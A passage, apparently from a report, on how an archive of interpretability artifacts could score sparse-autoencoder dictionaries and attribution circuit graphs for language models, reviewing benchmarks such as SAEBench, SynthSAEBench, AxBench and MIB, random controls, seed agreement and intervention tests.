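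Which dictionary is best often depends on the measure used. The Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the other designs but did best on five of the eight tests at the usual levels of sparsity. As dictionaries grew, they generally recovered more of the loss and had more accurate labels, but absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues argue against combining the scores into one because the weights would be arbitrary. A report should therefore list each score separately, as the PDB does.

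### One protocol for loss recovered

Loss recovered shows why an archive should compute scores itself instead of copying them from the depositor's paper. The loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The tester runs the model as normal, then with the dictionary's reconstruction in place of the activations, and finally with the activations removed, or "ablated". The score is

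loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_original)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the loss under reconstruction is 3.2. If ablation gives a loss of 10, the score is 6.8/7.0, or 97%. If ablation gives a loss of 5, the score is 1.8/2.0, or 90%. The dictionary and the 0.2 increase in loss are the same in both cases.

Either figure for ablation could be legitimate, because one researcher may set the activations to zero, as Karvonen and colleagues do, while another replaces them with their average, which usually disturbs the model less. The score also depends on the text. SAEBench uses 3,200 passages of 128 tokens from a public collection of web pages. It leaves out special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text, because some dictionaries were not trained on them. Including those tokens could give the same file a much worse score.

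Even the term "loss recovered" is ambiguous. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the increase in loss from reconstruction divided by the increase from ablation. By that definition, the dictionary above would score 3% or 10%, and a lower score would be better.

The archive should run the same protocol on every entry and report the three losses next to the ratio. In the example, the ratio is 97%, but the 0.2 rise in loss increases the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens it is choosing between) by 22%, which some users would find unacceptable.

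The report should also show loss recovered together with the number of active features. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, reconstructs activations perfectly if it uses as many components as there are activations, but the result is not sparse at all. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could also reconstruct perfectly with only one feature active at a time. It would explain nothing, because it would have a separate feature for every possible set of activations.

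### Two ranks for a dictionary

Like the PDB, an archive could give each dictionary two percentile ranks, one against the whole archive and one against similar dictionaries. "Similar" should mean the same model and layer, with about the same width and sparsity, because all of these affect the scores. Karvonen and colleagues found quite different patterns in Pythia-160M, a very small model, on the tests that use human concepts. They suspect that the model represents things like professions only weakly. A low probing score on such a model may therefore reflect the model rather than a flaw in the dictionary.

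In this invented example, an archive holds 2,000 dictionaries. A new entry for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B has 65,000 features, with 60 active on average. It is compared with the 40 entries for that layer that have the same number of features and average between 40 and 90 active. A higher rank within this group is better, as in the PDB.

| Measure | Result | Rank among all 2,000 | Rank among 40 similar entries |
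|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loss recovered | 0.96 | 45 | 80 |
| Label accuracy | 0.84 | 70 | 55 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.20 | 30 | 20 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.72 | 60 | 50 |

This dictionary recovers less of the loss than most dictionaries in the archive, but it is also sparser than most, and it does well against those of similar sparsity. It scores poorly on absorption in both comparisons, so someone who needs a feature that fires on every instance of a concept would be better served by another dictionary.

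This group is tiny by the PDB's standards and may have fewer than forty entries. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues aimed for six sparsity levels in each of seven designs, or about 42 dictionaries per width at one layer. Those dictionaries ranged from 20 to 640 active features. In a group of 40, overtaking one entry changes the rank by 2.5 percentile points. For most models, the archive would have to widen the group to include neighbouring layers or widths, and it should show the group's size beside the rank.

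Sparsity also differs from resolution because the maker of a dictionary chooses it, whereas a crystallographer has to accept the resolution that the crystal gives. The maker could choose a level where competing dictionaries are weak. Karvonen and colleagues advise developers to train at several levels between 20 and 200 active features. If depositors did this, the archive could plot performance across those levels, and depositors would find it harder to make the whole curve look good than a single point.

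### Testing the tests with planted features

People mostly want to know whether a dictionary's features match the concepts the model uses. Nobody knows the right answer for a language model, but researchers can create artificial activations from features they choose and see whether an SAE finds them.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 features in lists of 768 activations. About 34 features are active at once, and some are active far more often than others. Two thirds belong to trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, as with "golden retriever" and "dog". The standard test is to train a dictionary of 4,096 features on 200 million samples, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one data-centre processor. The tester then pairs each learned direction with a planted one and averages the cosine similarity across pairs, which is 1 for identical directions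 and 0 for perpendicular ones.

No SAE design recovered all the planted features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered them best, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their active features one after another, reduced the reconstruction error by exploiting accidental overlaps between planted features, without learning the features themselves.

SAEs did worse in a test by Korznikov and colleagues, who planted 3,200 features in only 100 activations and gave each SAE exactly the right width and sparsity. With a realistic mix of common and rare features, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the planted features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a similar design,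 recovered only three.

Some of this failure may come from crowding, which makes features harder to tell apart. By a rough calculation, each planted feature in that experiment has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. But crowding can't be the whole explanation, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and again found TopK well ahead. In both sets of experiments, an SAE could reconstruct activations well without finding the features behind them, so reconstruction scores alone are poor evidence that a dictionary is right.

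Researchers can also use planted features to check the other tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, scored them with artificial versions of three SAEBench tests, and compared the scores with how well each SAE had recovered the planted features. Chanin also ran the real tests five times on one dictionary from Google's first Gemma Scope release, changing only the random seed, to see how much the scores varied by chance. In the table, a correlation of +1 means a test ranks the SAEs in the same order as their true quality, and −1 means the reverse order.

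| Test | Score on the Gemma Scope dictionary | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with recovery of planted features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 | +0.70 |
| Label accuracy | 0.839 | 0.016 | Needs real language |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | Needs a real model |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 | +0.65 |
| SCR, 500 features deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
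| TPP, 500 features deleted | 0.345 | 0.039 | +0.60 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well, but SCR and TPP did not. Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the planted features, and SCR at its usual setting ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP at its usual setting did not correlate with true quality. On real SAEs with 500 features deleted, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made the dictionaries worse. Chanin recommends dropping both tests, and an archive should leave them out, much as the wwPDB dropped its misleading measure of ligand fit.

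Noise limits the remaining tests too. In the invented example, the probing score of 0.72 is not reliably different from anything between about 0.69 and 0.75, a range that might include most of the comparison group. The rank of 50 could change a lot if the archive reran the test. The archive should use a newer version of sparse probing, which has 113 datasets instead of five and so lowers the smallest reliable difference to 0.004.

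Chanin then tried a harder comparison between four close variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained from three random starts. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several tests, the best variant was different for each random start. An archive's report could probably separate a poor design from a good one, but it shouldn't encourage people to choose between two good ones based on a small difference in rank.

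### Controls with little or nothing to find

Planted features can't validate label accuracy, because measuring it requires real language. Heap and colleagues tested it by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. These were copies of Pythia models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in which random numbers replaced the trained weights. Another language model labelled 100 features from each dictionary. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked, and used the label to judge whether the right tokens were marked.

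Label scores for the trained and random networks largely overlapped in the larger models and differed more in the smallest ones. As a further control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random noise in place of each token, and the resulting labels did little better than guessing. So a dictionary can fail this test, but coming from an untrained network isn't enough to make it fail.

A likely reason is that the text itself is structured. A random network still produces much the same activations each time the word "Tuesday" appears, so an SAE can learn a feature for them. The label "the word Tuesday" will then be accurate, even though the network has learned nothing about days of the week.

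Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They also measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. They also cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Trained and random networks therefore give different dictionaries, but label accuracy does not reflect the difference. An archive could report the variety of tokens alongside label accuracy with almost no extra work, since the label test already collects the passages.

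Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and handicapped the dictionary instead. In one version they fixed all the feature directions at random and trained only the rest. In a second, the directions could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights, so that chance largely decided which inputs would activate each feature. These are their results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

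| Dictionary | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one feature | RAVEL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's summary, random baselines match trained SAEs in probing (0.69 against 0.72) and in causal editing, measured by RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). The two baseline scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained SAEs across the table. The trained SAEs also had a statistically significant advantage in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three training runs per dictionary, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons is weak evidence that the baselines and trained SAEs perform equally well.

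The second version is also less random than it sounds. Its directions can move as long as they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so each can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with some learned direction. This freedom might explain some of the version's good scores, but evidently not all. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with a learned direction, the RAVEL score fell no lower than 0.681 and the probing score fell from 0.659 to 0.637.

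Guessing scores 0.50 on the probing test. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 at the same layer by probing the model's raw activations without any dictionary, and a trained SAE gets about 0.72. Training the dictionary therefore adds a small but real gain of about 0.07, which readers can't see if they are given only the 0.72. Training has a clearer effect on label accuracy in one comparison. The trained SAE averaged 0.90, whereas only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 when the encoder was fixed at random. But the dictionary with directions kept near random averaged 0.88.

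Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs". That seems right, because when an evaluation gives two SAEs the same score, the evaluation may be faulty and the SAEs may still differ in quality.

### Agreement between training runs

If a model had one true set of features and SAEs found it, two training runs should give the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on one MLP of Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights.

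The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two dictionaries using an algorithm that maximizes their average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's directions and once on the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with 131,000 features per dictionary.

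Adding more runs lowered the share of unmatched features only slowly. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Any single dictionary is therefore likely to lack many interpretable features.

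These percentages depend on the training setup. SAEs with the older penalty on feature strength agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared. Longer training increased agreement, while more features or more active features reduced it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Low agreement is then less alarming, but it is still a problem for a paper whose argument depends on one particular feature.

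Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's researchers that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope release began from the same random seed. Similarities between dictionaries from neighbouring layers might therefore be partly due to the shared seed. An archive can keep researchers from overlooking this by also recording the seed for the starting weights in each entry.

### Comparison with simpler methods

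A dictionary could be useful even if it doesn't match any true list of features. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested usefulness by comparing SAEs with other ways of detecting and steering concepts. It used 500 concepts from Gemma Scope's labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote texts that contained each concept. The detection test set also included hard cases, where a related word appeared in a different sense.

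In the steering test, each method had to push the model towards a concept while the model answered ordinary instructions. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether the concept was present, on relevance to the instruction and on fluency. Wu and colleagues combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, so an answer that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignored the instruction would score 0 overall.

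Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by retraining the model. For detection, one of the best methods was difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task. According to Chanin, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also found that classifiers using SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression, even with scarce data or noisy labels. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results on a safety-related task and gave SAEs a lower priority, though the company released Gemma Scope 2 the same year.

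Defenders of SAEs dispute the steering result. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) applies AxBench's ratings to two layers of Gemma-2-9B, using material from several Stack Exchange forums, and concludes that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". This is a modest claim, but if the best method depends on the set-up, an archive shouldn't list a single steering score as a fixed property of a dictionary.

AxBench also tests the label together with the feature. If a label is wrong, steering with that feature will produce the wrong concept, and the feature will look useless even if it reliably does something else. This is a reason for an archive to run the test, since users search by label and will run into the same problem. The report should describe the result as a score for labelled features.

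The comparison is also somewhat unfair to SAEs because difference-in-means needs someone to think of each concept first and supply examples (144 per concept in AxBench, half of them without the concept). An SAE needs neither and may find concepts that nobody thought to look for, which is the main reason to share a dictionary. None of these tests measures discovery. They are better at showing that a dictionary is often not worth using for a concept someone already knows.

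### What chemistry supplies

The PDB can test every atomic model against bond lengths and angles that chemists measured independently. Interpretability researchers have no comparable standard for features. Nobody knows how many features a given layer should have, how often a true feature should be active, or how similar two true features can be. Sparsity is the closest thing to a rule, but designers train dictionaries to be sparse, so sparsity doesn't show that the features are correct. A feature that is active on 40% of tokens looks suspicious, but the model may use it.

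Human concepts allow a limited check. The tests for absorption and sparse probing rely on facts people already know, such as which words begin with S and which texts are in French. But the 35 probing tasks in SAEBench, with one feature each, examine at most 35 of 65,000 features, or about 0.05%. Knowing that a text is in French also doesn't show that the model has a single direction for French. Chanin notes that a model might represent the letter L with separate features for the capital and the lowercase letter. A dictionary that accurately reproduced those features would then do badly on a one-feature test for L.

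Outside knowledge is plentiful in protein biology. Protein language models train on sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists have spent decades recording what the parts of proteins do. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) checked an SAE's features against more than 20 sources of such records and compared the shapes of the protein regions that activated each feature. Of 10,240 features, 615 picked out consistently similar structures in proteins that nobody had annotated.

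Researchers can check a protein model's features against known protein shapes, many of them from the PDB, whereas linguistics has no comparable reference for models of English. But a mismatch is hard to interpret, because the reference may be incomplete. Silberg and colleagues found at least 491 cases where a feature appeared to be right and a standard classification of protein structures lacked the entry. An archive that required features to match the classification might have marked them as errors.

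### Substitutes for chemical knowledge

Planted features provide a known answer, but they can test only the recipe used to train a deposited dictionary, because an SAE trained on Gemma's activations can't be meaningfully tested on artificial ones. The archive could run each new recipe once on SynthSAEBench and link the result to every dictionary that used it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower bound because its features are sparse directions by construction, as SAEs assume. A recipe that fails under those conditions is unlikely to do better on a real model. Passing is much weaker evidence that a recipe works on real models, since real features may have other shapes, such as the helix that some researchers have found for numbers.

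The result of a check with planted features also depends on how people plant them. In Chanin's audit, the correlation between SCR and true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variations of the artificial data. Developers can also now tune a recipe to a fixed benchmark with little effort. Lin and colleagues report that Chanin has already experimented with letting Claude autonomously improve SAEs against SynthSAEBench. An archive that relied on planted features would therefore need to generate new sets regularly and keep the current one private.

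Random controls show how much of a score a dictionary can get without full training. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three handicapped versions beside any new design, on the same data, and comparing them measure by measure. Each SAE in their study took about 12 hours on one data-centre processor, so a full set of controls would take about 36. That is reasonable for a single dictionary, but for a release of several hundred the archive would have to test a sample. The report could then print "0.72 (random control 0.69)", which would be more informative than a percentile rank but would still not show which features to trust. If the depositor trained on proprietary text, the archive would have to train both the controls and a comparison dictionary on public text, and the result would apply only indirectly to the deposited dictionary.

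Agreement across seeds is the only one of the three checks that scores each feature, much as the PDB's local measures score each amino acid. It requires a second training run, which takes as much compute as the first, and each feature's page could then show whether the feature appeared in both runs. In a dictionary like the one for Llama 3 8B, about 39,000 of the 131,000 features would pass. Agreement doesn't prove a feature correct, because both runs have the same objective and can produce the same errors. Absorption, for instance, results from the pressure for sparsity, which a new seed does not remove. A feature that appears in only one run can also be correct, like the one for Supreme Court citations.

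Despite these limits, the archive should probably ask for a second run first, and also for random controls when a paper's argument depends on a dictionary's scores. A researcher choosing one feature to study would learn more from whether it reappears in another run than from the dictionary's average label accuracy.

A poor result on any of the substitute checks wouldn't justify refusing a dictionary, just as the PDB doesn't refuse a structure for having outliers. The dictionary archive could refuse a plainly broken file, for instance if the model's predictions are worse with the reconstruction than with the activations deleted, or if nearly every feature is unused.

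## Checking a shared circuit graph

Faults in a circuit graph's dictionary carry over to the graph, and each step in building the graph can add more. Researchers can score how much of a model's computation a graph accounts for, but a graph with a high score can still be wrong. To test the graph, someone has to change the real model and see whether it responds as the graph predicts, preferably on prompts that the graph's author did not choose.

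### From a prompt to a graph

The software runs the model on the prompt and records which transcoder features are active at each token. The transcoders replace the model's MLPs and can produce the same output through different intermediate steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues built a graph with per-layer transcoders and found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. With a cross-layer transcoder, the whole path collapsed into features in layer 1. The second graph is easier to read, but in the first, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the model does this too, the second graph leaves this out.

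By default, a graph includes only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises the person in a question. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher needs to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but the graph omits them because they are inactive.

The software freezes the attention patterns, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Models complete this by finding what followed "Aunt" earlier in the text. The graph has edges from the first "Sally" to the output but leaves out the role of "Aunt", which is the interesting part. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also didn't show how the model identified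 1945 as the correct answer.

With attention frozen, the edges into a feature sum to its total input. If three earlier nodes contribute 1.0, 0.6 and −0.4, the total is 1.2. This sum is exact for the stand-in model, but the real model may respond differently once anything changes.

The software then adds the error nodes. These have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace a path back beyond them. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the user disguised a malware request with odd spelling and capital letters, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so it was impossible to tell what had triggered the refusal.

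The last step is pruning. The software drops the minus signs and rescales each node's inputs to add up to 1, so the three contributions above become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If N is the table of these shares for the whole graph, N² gives the influence along two-step paths, N³ along three-step paths, and so on. The total is

N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The software ranks the nodes by their total influence on the output and cuts the list off at the pruning threshold, then does much the same with the edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as arbitrary. Because the ranking ignores signs, a feature that works against the answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

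### Two scores for coverage

Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores for how much of a graph's influence comes from features and how much from error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives short definitions of both. The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs:

completeness = Σ I(n) · f(n) / Σ I(n)

Here I(n) is the influence of node n on the output, and f(n) is the share of its input that comes from features or the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. For example, if a graph has two nodes with influences of 0.7 and 0.3, and f(n) is 0.8 for the first and 0.5 for the second, completeness is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71.

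The replacement score is stricter, because it follows whole paths. Every path traced back from the output ends either at a token of the prompt or at an error node, and the score is the share of influence that gets back to the prompt:

replacement = I(tokens) / (I(tokens) + I(errors))

For one prompt from a patent, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. Per-layer transcoders scored almost the same on completeness (0.78) but only 0.37 on replacement.

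Path length probably explains much of that gap. In graphs for a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If about a fifth of the input at every step comes from error nodes, the share that avoids them along the whole path is roughly 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the per-layer ones, close to the actual scores. The cross-layer graph may score higher mainly because it has fewer steps, and the Copenhagen example suggests that some of the steps it leaves out are real.

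This is one reason to treat both scores as measures of coverage. Another is that a graph can get a perfect score without helping anyone understand the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs directly from a model's neurons, with no dictionary. If such a graph includes every neuron, its replacement score is 1.0 because there is no error left. A wrong label on a feature also doesn't affect either score.

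Imitating the model better can lower the replacement score. In their joint study, Lindsey and colleagues gave a set of GPT-2 transcoders extra training to match the model's predictions. The mismatch between the two sets of predictions, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

The scores also depend on which version of the graph someone measures. When the software prunes a feature, that feature's contribution counts as error. One of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs had a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default 55, and 0.58 with 27. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that Neuronpedia's own versions of both scores count only the features the user has grouped. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the simplified diagrams in their paper because the diagrams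 often omit necessary but boring parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". An archive should score the full graph, the pruned graph and the published diagram, since most readers will only look at the diagram.

### What interventions add

Researchers can test a graph by intervening on the real model. If the graph has a path from feature A through features B and C to the output, they can suppress A and check whether B, C and the output change as expected.

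The first link in that chain is a weak test. Ameisen and colleagues explain that, with attention frozen, the effect of A on B is "nearly forced" to match the graph, because the graph and the experiment use the same fixed weights. A depositor who reports only that suppressing A reduced B has therefore shown very little. Testing whether the change carries on to C and the output is more informative.

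Ameisen and colleagues ran a more demanding test on the sum 36 + 59, and their graph partly failed it. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had taken the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 of 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the last digit from the rough size of the sum, but it did not fully capture how the model computes that digit.

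They also ran broader tests on their 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they suppressed each feature in the graph in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so influence is a fairly good guide to what matters. They then disturbed the stand-in and the real model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable about neighbouring layers than about effects that pass through many.

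Researchers choose the layers, strength and method of an intervention, and these choices can change the result. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They also adjusted the strength. In an acronym example, reversing one group of features at its original strength hardly changed the output, but reversing it at five times that strength did. This is reasonable when exploring a model, but it makes a positive result more likely. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use constrained patching, which holds the MLP outputs in the chosen layers fixed so that the change can't spread there, while the library by Hanna and colleagues lets it spread by default. Two people could run what looks like the same test and get different answers, so an archive should fix the method, layers and strength in advance.

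### Benchmarks for circuit-finding methods

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding circuits. Unlike the graphs on Neuronpedia, most of these circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLPs instead of features, and each describes a task over many prompts.

The benchmark has four tasks. One is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the others are arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each prompt comes with a fixed altered version, which usually calls for a different answer. To test a circuit, Mueller and colleagues run the original prompt but replace everything outside the circuit with activations from the altered one. They measure m, the model's preference for the original answer over the altered one, and calculate

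faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where "empty" means that they have replaced every component. If m is 5 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 3.8 for the circuit under test, faithfulness is 4.8/6, or 0.8.

As with loss recovered, the choice of replacement value can change the result greatly. *an evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a part of the model that has the same non-zero output on every prompt in the task. If the circuit leaves that part out, setting its output to zero will probably ruin the score, while replacing it with the output from another prompt won't lower it.

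Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. A method's main score is the area between its faithfulness curve and the ideal value of 1, so zero is best. Scoring across all ten sizes avoids rewarding a researcher for picking a convenient one.

They also trained a small model to complete the sentences about names using a circuit they had specified, following an earlier benchmark, InterpBench. Since they knew which connections were in the circuit, they could measure how often a method ranked a true connection above a false one. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

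| Method | Distance from ideal, GPT-2 Small (0 is best) | Distance from ideal, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (0 is best) | Known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Fast estimate of the same effect | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Refined estimate, based on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Refined estimate, based on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

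Replacing each connection in turn gave the best result on GPT-2 but scored 0.28 on the known circuit, which is worse than guessing. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and they note that testing connections one at a time can miss the effects of changing several together. The known circuit comes from one artificial model on one task, so this result is weak evidence about the method in general. Still, it shows that a method can preserve one model's behaviour well and fail to find the right connections in another.

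An archive couldn't test a deposited graph with this benchmark, because the graph covers a single prompt. Instead, it could run each new version of the graph-making software on models with known circuits and link the results to the graphs made with that version.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Known circuits are useful partly because an ordinary network may have no single correct circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every possible explanation of some very small networks. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tested all its circuits and found 85 that still gave perfect answers with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per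 circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. Even though they required the network to respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm would, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Interventions can rule out bad explanations but may still leave several incompatible ones.

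Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

These networks are tiny, and many of the 85 circuits may differ only by a harmless connection. The number of explanations also fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on up to four logic gates at once. This is mildly encouraging, because a language model's weights have to support many tasks. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether a unique explanation is necessary. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. An archive should still let people deposit rival graphs for the same prompt, and avoid describing any one of them as the mechanism.

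Comparing circuits raises the same difficulty. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained versions of a 416-million-parameter model to choose the next step in short logical proofs. When they compared the top ten attention heads in the circuits of two versions, the overlap was high. But many heads had tied scores, and the software always broke the ties the same way. When Sheng and Fu broke them at random, the overlap fell sharply. Overlap between groups of connections was low throughout, and sometimes close to chance. They recommend that researchers state which circuit they report, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others.

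### How much a graph changes with the settings

In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned the graph for each prompt in nine ways, using 50 short factual prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 20 on Llama-3.2-1B. Two pruned versions of a graph had about a third of their combined edges in common (0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama). Parekh deliberately chose settings that prune differently, such as few nodes with many edges and many nodes with few edges, so graphs made with more usual settings would probably agree better. All nine versions used the same dictionary. Two training runs can produce dictionaries that share fewer than half their features, so a new dictionary could change a graph much more than new pruning thresholds do.

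The edges that survived all nine settings were about 40 times fewer than those that appeared under at least one, but on Gemma they carried 81% of the full graph's total edge weight. The random control makes that share less impressive. With five settings, the surviving edges carried more weight than the same number of edges picked at random from the pruned graphs on only 20 of the 50 prompts. With nine settings, they did so on 37.

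Interventions separated them more clearly. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the surviving nodes' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4 for the surviving nodes, 6.8 for equally many random nodes, 1.6 for nodes chosen to match the survivors' influence, and 34.2 for all the nodes in any pruned version. Oddly, the influence-matched nodes had less effect than the random ones. With 20 prompts this could be chance, but it is another reason not to rely on influence alone.

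Stability also seems to help when researchers look for circuits over a whole task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Some of the most effective entries combined several methods or filtered out components whose effects were unstable.

Another problem is that the same step may involve different features when the prompt changes. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for whole tasks, where a circuit found on one variant of a task can do poorly on another variant and share few connections with that variant's circuit.

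*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces how a model comes to represent a chosen concept. Its results are more encouraging, as it reports that the graphs share a stable core of features across prompts. However, its overlap of about 0.9 is between neighbouring layers on a single prompt, so it doesn't measure agreement between prompts.

### A report for one graph

An archive's report on a circuit graph could have four parts:

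| Part | What the archive does | Can it run automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Calculates both scores for the full graph, the pruned graph and the published diagram, and marks the edges that survive several pruning settings | Yes, from the deposited files |
| Original prompt | Repeats the depositor's interventions with a standard method and strength | Yes, if the depositor lists the feature groups and predicted effects |
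| Withheld prompts | Repeats them on paraphrases that the archive chooses after the deposit | Mostly, though a person should read a sample of the paraphrases |
| Random control | Repeats them on random groups of features from the same prompts | Yes |

Coverage takes the least computing time. Pruning each graph in several ways and comparing the results took Parekh 0.19 seconds on top of the original calculation. The other three parts require running the model, so the company or an auditor would have to do them for a closed model.

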